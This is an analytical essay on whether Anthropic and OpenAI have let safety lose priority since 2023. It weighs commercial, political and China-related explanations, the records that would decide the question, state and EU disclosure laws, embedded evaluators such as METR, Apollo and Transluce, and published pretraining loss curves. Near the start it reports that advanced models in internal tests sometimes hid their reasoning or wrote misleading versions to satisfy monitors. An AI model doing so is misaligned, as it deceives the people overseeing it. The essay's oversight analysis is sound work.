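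By late November, the worry had become more specific. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. They also said that in internal tests, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some researchers thought they could solve this problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

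Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. But the models were still unreleased, so executives hadn't yet done what these employees feared. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and six days later it announced its pretraining delay and the hold on general releases.

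The article also bears on whether that delay was genuine. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned delaying pretraining for security reasons. If that was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before Amodei's announcement brought good publicity and a higher share price. Mills's sources may also have pushed the company towards the delay, since executives who know their staff are talking to reporters have another reason to be careful.

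Some people in these debates would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could accept every warning from its safety staff about releases and still develop stronger models as fast as before.

Anthropic's safety culture may also have weakened without anyone deciding that it should. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had sometimes struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Five people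 are too few to establish how the staff as a whole think, but their account is plausible. A company that hires this quickly can't easily choose everyone for their commitment to safety, and people have many reasons besides its mission to join a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Outside the company, former allies have become much more hostile. Coxon joined more than 100 protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions, which needn't mean that Anthropic is the least careful company. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to be uncontrollable would worry most about whichever company seems likely to build it first, even if that company had the best safety team.

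## What records would show the cause, and who can get them

If safety has lost priority at a company since 2023, the cause may be commercial pressure, but the company's leaders may also have wanted to please a new government or feared that China would get ahead. They may have found their early safety rules unworkable, or come to think that the danger was smaller than they had believed. Safety would weaken at different times and at different companies depending on which explanation is right.

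### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | When safety should weaken | Where it should weaken | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | When a rival catches up or a launch is near | Mostly in work that delays products or doesn't help sell them | Safety keeps its share while the company is losing customers |
| Political pressure | After elections and official threats | At every company that needs the government's goodwill | The weakening began before the government changed |
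| Fear of China | After a Chinese advance | At American companies, but not in security against theft | The company cut safety when only an American rival had caught up |
| Unworkable rules | After staff tried and failed to apply a rule | Only in the rules that failed | The new rule is much cheaper to follow |
| Lower estimates of risk | After new evidence about a danger | Only in work on that danger | Private estimates of the risk hadn't fallen |

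Timing can't always distinguish these causes, because some of them coincided. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. When Google and OpenAI loosened their safety frameworks over the next three months, they could have been reacting to China's advance, the commercial threat from R1, or the change of government.

Politics can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had broadened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, before the election. It also defied the Pentagon the same week it dropped its general promise to pause. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company supported California's safety law when doing so was "politically perilous". Politics may have mattered more at Google and OpenAI. The White House began asking for safety commitments in September 2026, so a company that had loosened its rules to please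 the government should now be willing to tighten them. A company that had loosened them under commercial pressure would be more likely to sign the accord and keep its looser rules.

A company that feared China would have a strong reason to protect its model weights, because a thief could hand them to a Chinese rival. If it cut security along with its other safety work, fear of China would be a poor explanation for the cuts. More security spending wouldn't prove much, since theft would also hurt the company commercially. Support for limits on chip exports is a better sign of that fear, because the limits slow Chinese developers directly. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting them while Anthropic still does, which makes fear of China a less convincing excuse for OpenAI.

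If a rule was truly unworkable, the company's own testers should have complained about it before any model came close to triggering it, and the company should have replaced it with something about as demanding. Outsiders can rarely check either. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies don't publish a log of changes with reasons, it is hard to tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

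Lower estimates of risk might explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger, but they are a poor explanation for a general decline in the priority of safety in 2026, when Amodei was calling that period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

### A share sale as a test

Anthropic's share sale looks like a good way to isolate the effect of commercial pressure, because it gave the company many new investors who want a return but didn't make Chinese AI better or the models less dangerous. A researcher could compare Anthropic before and after the sale with a company that didn't sell shares. In an invented example, a company called Alder sells shares to the public at the start of 2027, and another called Birch doesn't.

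| Safety's share of compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Birch | 11% | 10.5% | 10% |

Alder's share fell by two percentage points in the year after the sale, and Birch's fell by half a point. Whatever affected both companies, such as a new president, presumably explains half a point of Alder's fall, and the other 1.5 points look like the effect of the sale. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

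But Alder's share had also fallen by 1.5 points more than Birch's in the year before the sale. The sale may have made no difference, or Alder's managers may have started cutting safety work in 2026 to make the company more attractive to investors, in which case the prospect of a sale led to the cuts. The numbers fit both explanations, and only internal documents from 2026 could show which is right.

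A share sale also changes several things at once. It brings in cash, which could relieve commercial pressure. If the company spends that cash on chips for customers, safety's share of compute falls even if nobody cuts safety work. Some safety staff sell their shares and leave. Rivals also react to the sale, so comparing the company with them no longer isolates the sale's effect. OpenAI is an especially poor comparison for Birch because it has been preparing its own share sale.

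A simple comparison of Anthropic before and after its actual share sale could be badly misleading. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it was delaying pretraining and moving more than 100 engineers to safety. Anyone who compared October with December would conclude that going public had made Anthropic more careful.

The timing of launches may offer a cleaner test. Anthropic now has to report its results every quarter. If investors are pushing it to hurry, launches should start to cluster just before quarters end, and testing times should get shorter then too. There is no reason to expect other possible causes, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a new estimate of risk, to follow Anthropic's reporting dates.

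### The records that would decide it

| Record | What it would show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and compute, on one definition for several years | Whether safety's share fell, and when | Rename teams, or count ordinary training as safety |
| Planned and actual testing time for each model | Whether launches cut tests short | Plan short tests from the start, or change the model after testing |
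| What safety staff recommended and what executives did | How often safety lost, and to what | Discourage written objections, or log many trivial ones and accept them |
| Board minutes and papers | What directors knew, and what they weighed it against | Settle things by phone and record only the outcome |
| Executives' bonus criteria | What the company pays its leaders to achieve | Set safety goals that are easy to meet, or that pay very little |

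The dates in these records matter as much as the totals. If safety's share of compute fell the month after a rival's launch, and that month's board papers discuss lost customers, commercial pressure is the likely cause. If the papers instead discuss a threshold that nobody could measure, commercial pressure probably isn't the cause.

A fixed definition of safety work would stop a company from changing what it counts, but staff could still change their job titles. An auditor could avoid relying on titles by picking 50 technical staff at random each year and asking what they had worked on.

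Outsiders already have a few figures for actual testing time. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) before each was released. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much time was planned. Ten days is fine if Anthropic and METR had agreed on ten, but worrying if they had agreed on 20.

Records of overruled advice should include what the safety staff first asked for. If they wanted a six-week delay, settled for one week and signed off on the launch, a log of final recommendations would show only that executives had agreed with the staff.

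Tying part of an executive's bonus to safety can look impressive without changing the executive's decisions. Suppose an executive can earn a $1 million bonus, a fifth of which depends on safety, and also owns $50 million of the company's shares. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% would cost the executive $1 million, five times the safety part of the bonus.

### What the law makes companies disclose

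California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. This partly provides the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted, though each company writes its own explanation. Developers also have to publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

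Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A company can also promise less in the document that the law makes binding. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin criticised it for being weaker than the company's main policy and for having no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

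New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Congress could still override both laws. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have displaced a good deal of state law.

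In the European Union, rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, though Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The code also asks them to give appropriate staff, money and compute to the people who manage risk. This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing priority, but companies report to the AI Office largely in confidence and have wide discretion over what is appropriate.

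None of the three requires a company to publish the share of its staff or compute devoted to safety, its planned testing times, or the advice its executives overruled.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees already know much of this. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But it protects only people whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law would not protect a safety tester who told a newspaper that executives had halved the testing time. Even a report to the attorney general might not qualify, because shortening a test isn't illegal unless the company had promised a longer one.

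When Anthropic went public, its staff also gained the federal protection given to employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people whose information leads to large fines. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly, employees who knew otherwise could report the statement as false.

#### Filings and lawsuits

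Anthropic's regular accounts may contain no more about safety spending than its prospectus did. Its first annual filings, due in 2027, should be more useful on pay, because listed companies have to explain how they set their top executives' bonuses, though they can leave out targets that would help competitors. Microsoft, for example, disclosed that in 2024, after hackers had broken into its systems, it tied a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose, but its board can generally choose how to measure this.

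Board minutes usually become public only through the courts. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand them if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders did this after the 737 MAX crashes, and used the documents to argue that the board had no regular process for discussing aircraft safety. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has also made internal material public, including testimony by Ilya Sutskever about sending fellow directors a 52-page memo that criticised Altman.

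People are more candid in writing they don't expect outsiders to read, so these documents can be better evidence than anything a company publishes. But lawyers pick the passages that help their side, and they can only get documents that bear on their claim. Executives who expect to be sued also write less down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could see many of these records without a lawsuit. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Signatories of the White House accord pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but a company could keep that pledge without giving anyone an employee's access.

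#### At Anthropic

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests how much such a team could learn. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how, over 11 weeks from August, METR's staff studied the company's training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

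Readers can't judge that estimate for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss.

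METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

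In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement wasn't false, but readers needed the private version to see that it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

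METR therefore had the compute and staffing figures an outsider would need to work out safety's share, but it used them to study how fast research was going. Anthropic considers compute figures commercially sensitive, but it could let METR publish safety's share as a single percentage, using a definition they had agreed in advance, which would tell a rival very little.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under unpaid agreements. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million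 a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic's business. A bigger worry may be that Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI, which is easier if they trust the models.

#### At OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what goes on inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of what Altman promised.

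Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the review in unusual detail. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see its findings on the newest models, which may be the most worrying. The full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

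Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

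These limits matter a great deal for finding out whether a manager overruled a tester, because the tester couldn't talk to an outsider without the company knowing. They may not matter much for testing a model.

The terms are still better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Now OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how any redactions affect its conclusions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but if the wait is long enough, bad findings could come out only after a launch.

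GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can find a flaw, but it can't show whether safety is gaining or losing priority. GovAI suggests starting with the monitoring of AI agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. These are good places to look for danger, but the assessments would also have to cover budgets, testing schedules and overruled advice before evaluators could say much about priority.

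### What the loss curves can show

OpenAI has also published a rough measure of how fast it is moving, and Anthropic followed in December with a loss curve of its own. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%, and a loss of 0.68 to about 51%.

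In November OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chief scientist expects further transformative abilities to appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. That drop would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

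OpenAI published the curve even though, as Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The curve is decent evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has sped up, but the faster rate is based on less than a year of models. Cotra and colleagues also plot most of the models by release date, so if OpenAI held a finished model back for four months, its progress would look slower than it was. The curve can't show whether safety work sped up too.

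Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a 25% chance, the loss is 1.39. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69 per token, although the prediction is just as good. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this.

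If companies agreed to a limit on loss, they would also have a reason to make their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick, but probably not every subtler one.

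The largest gap is that the published loss figure doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI measures loss on the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining.

This gap has probably hidden a lot of progress already. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss curve barely steepened for almost two more years. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's index covers the whole field and OpenAI's curve covers only one company, but it suggests that models can improve quickly while pretraining loss falls slowly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned of a similar problem for laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining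 runs.

Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough that further training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could stop pretraining, publish a flat curve and still reach the most dangerous stage of development. To show that it had slowed down, it would also have to disclose how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning and when its researchers start using each new model. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check both.
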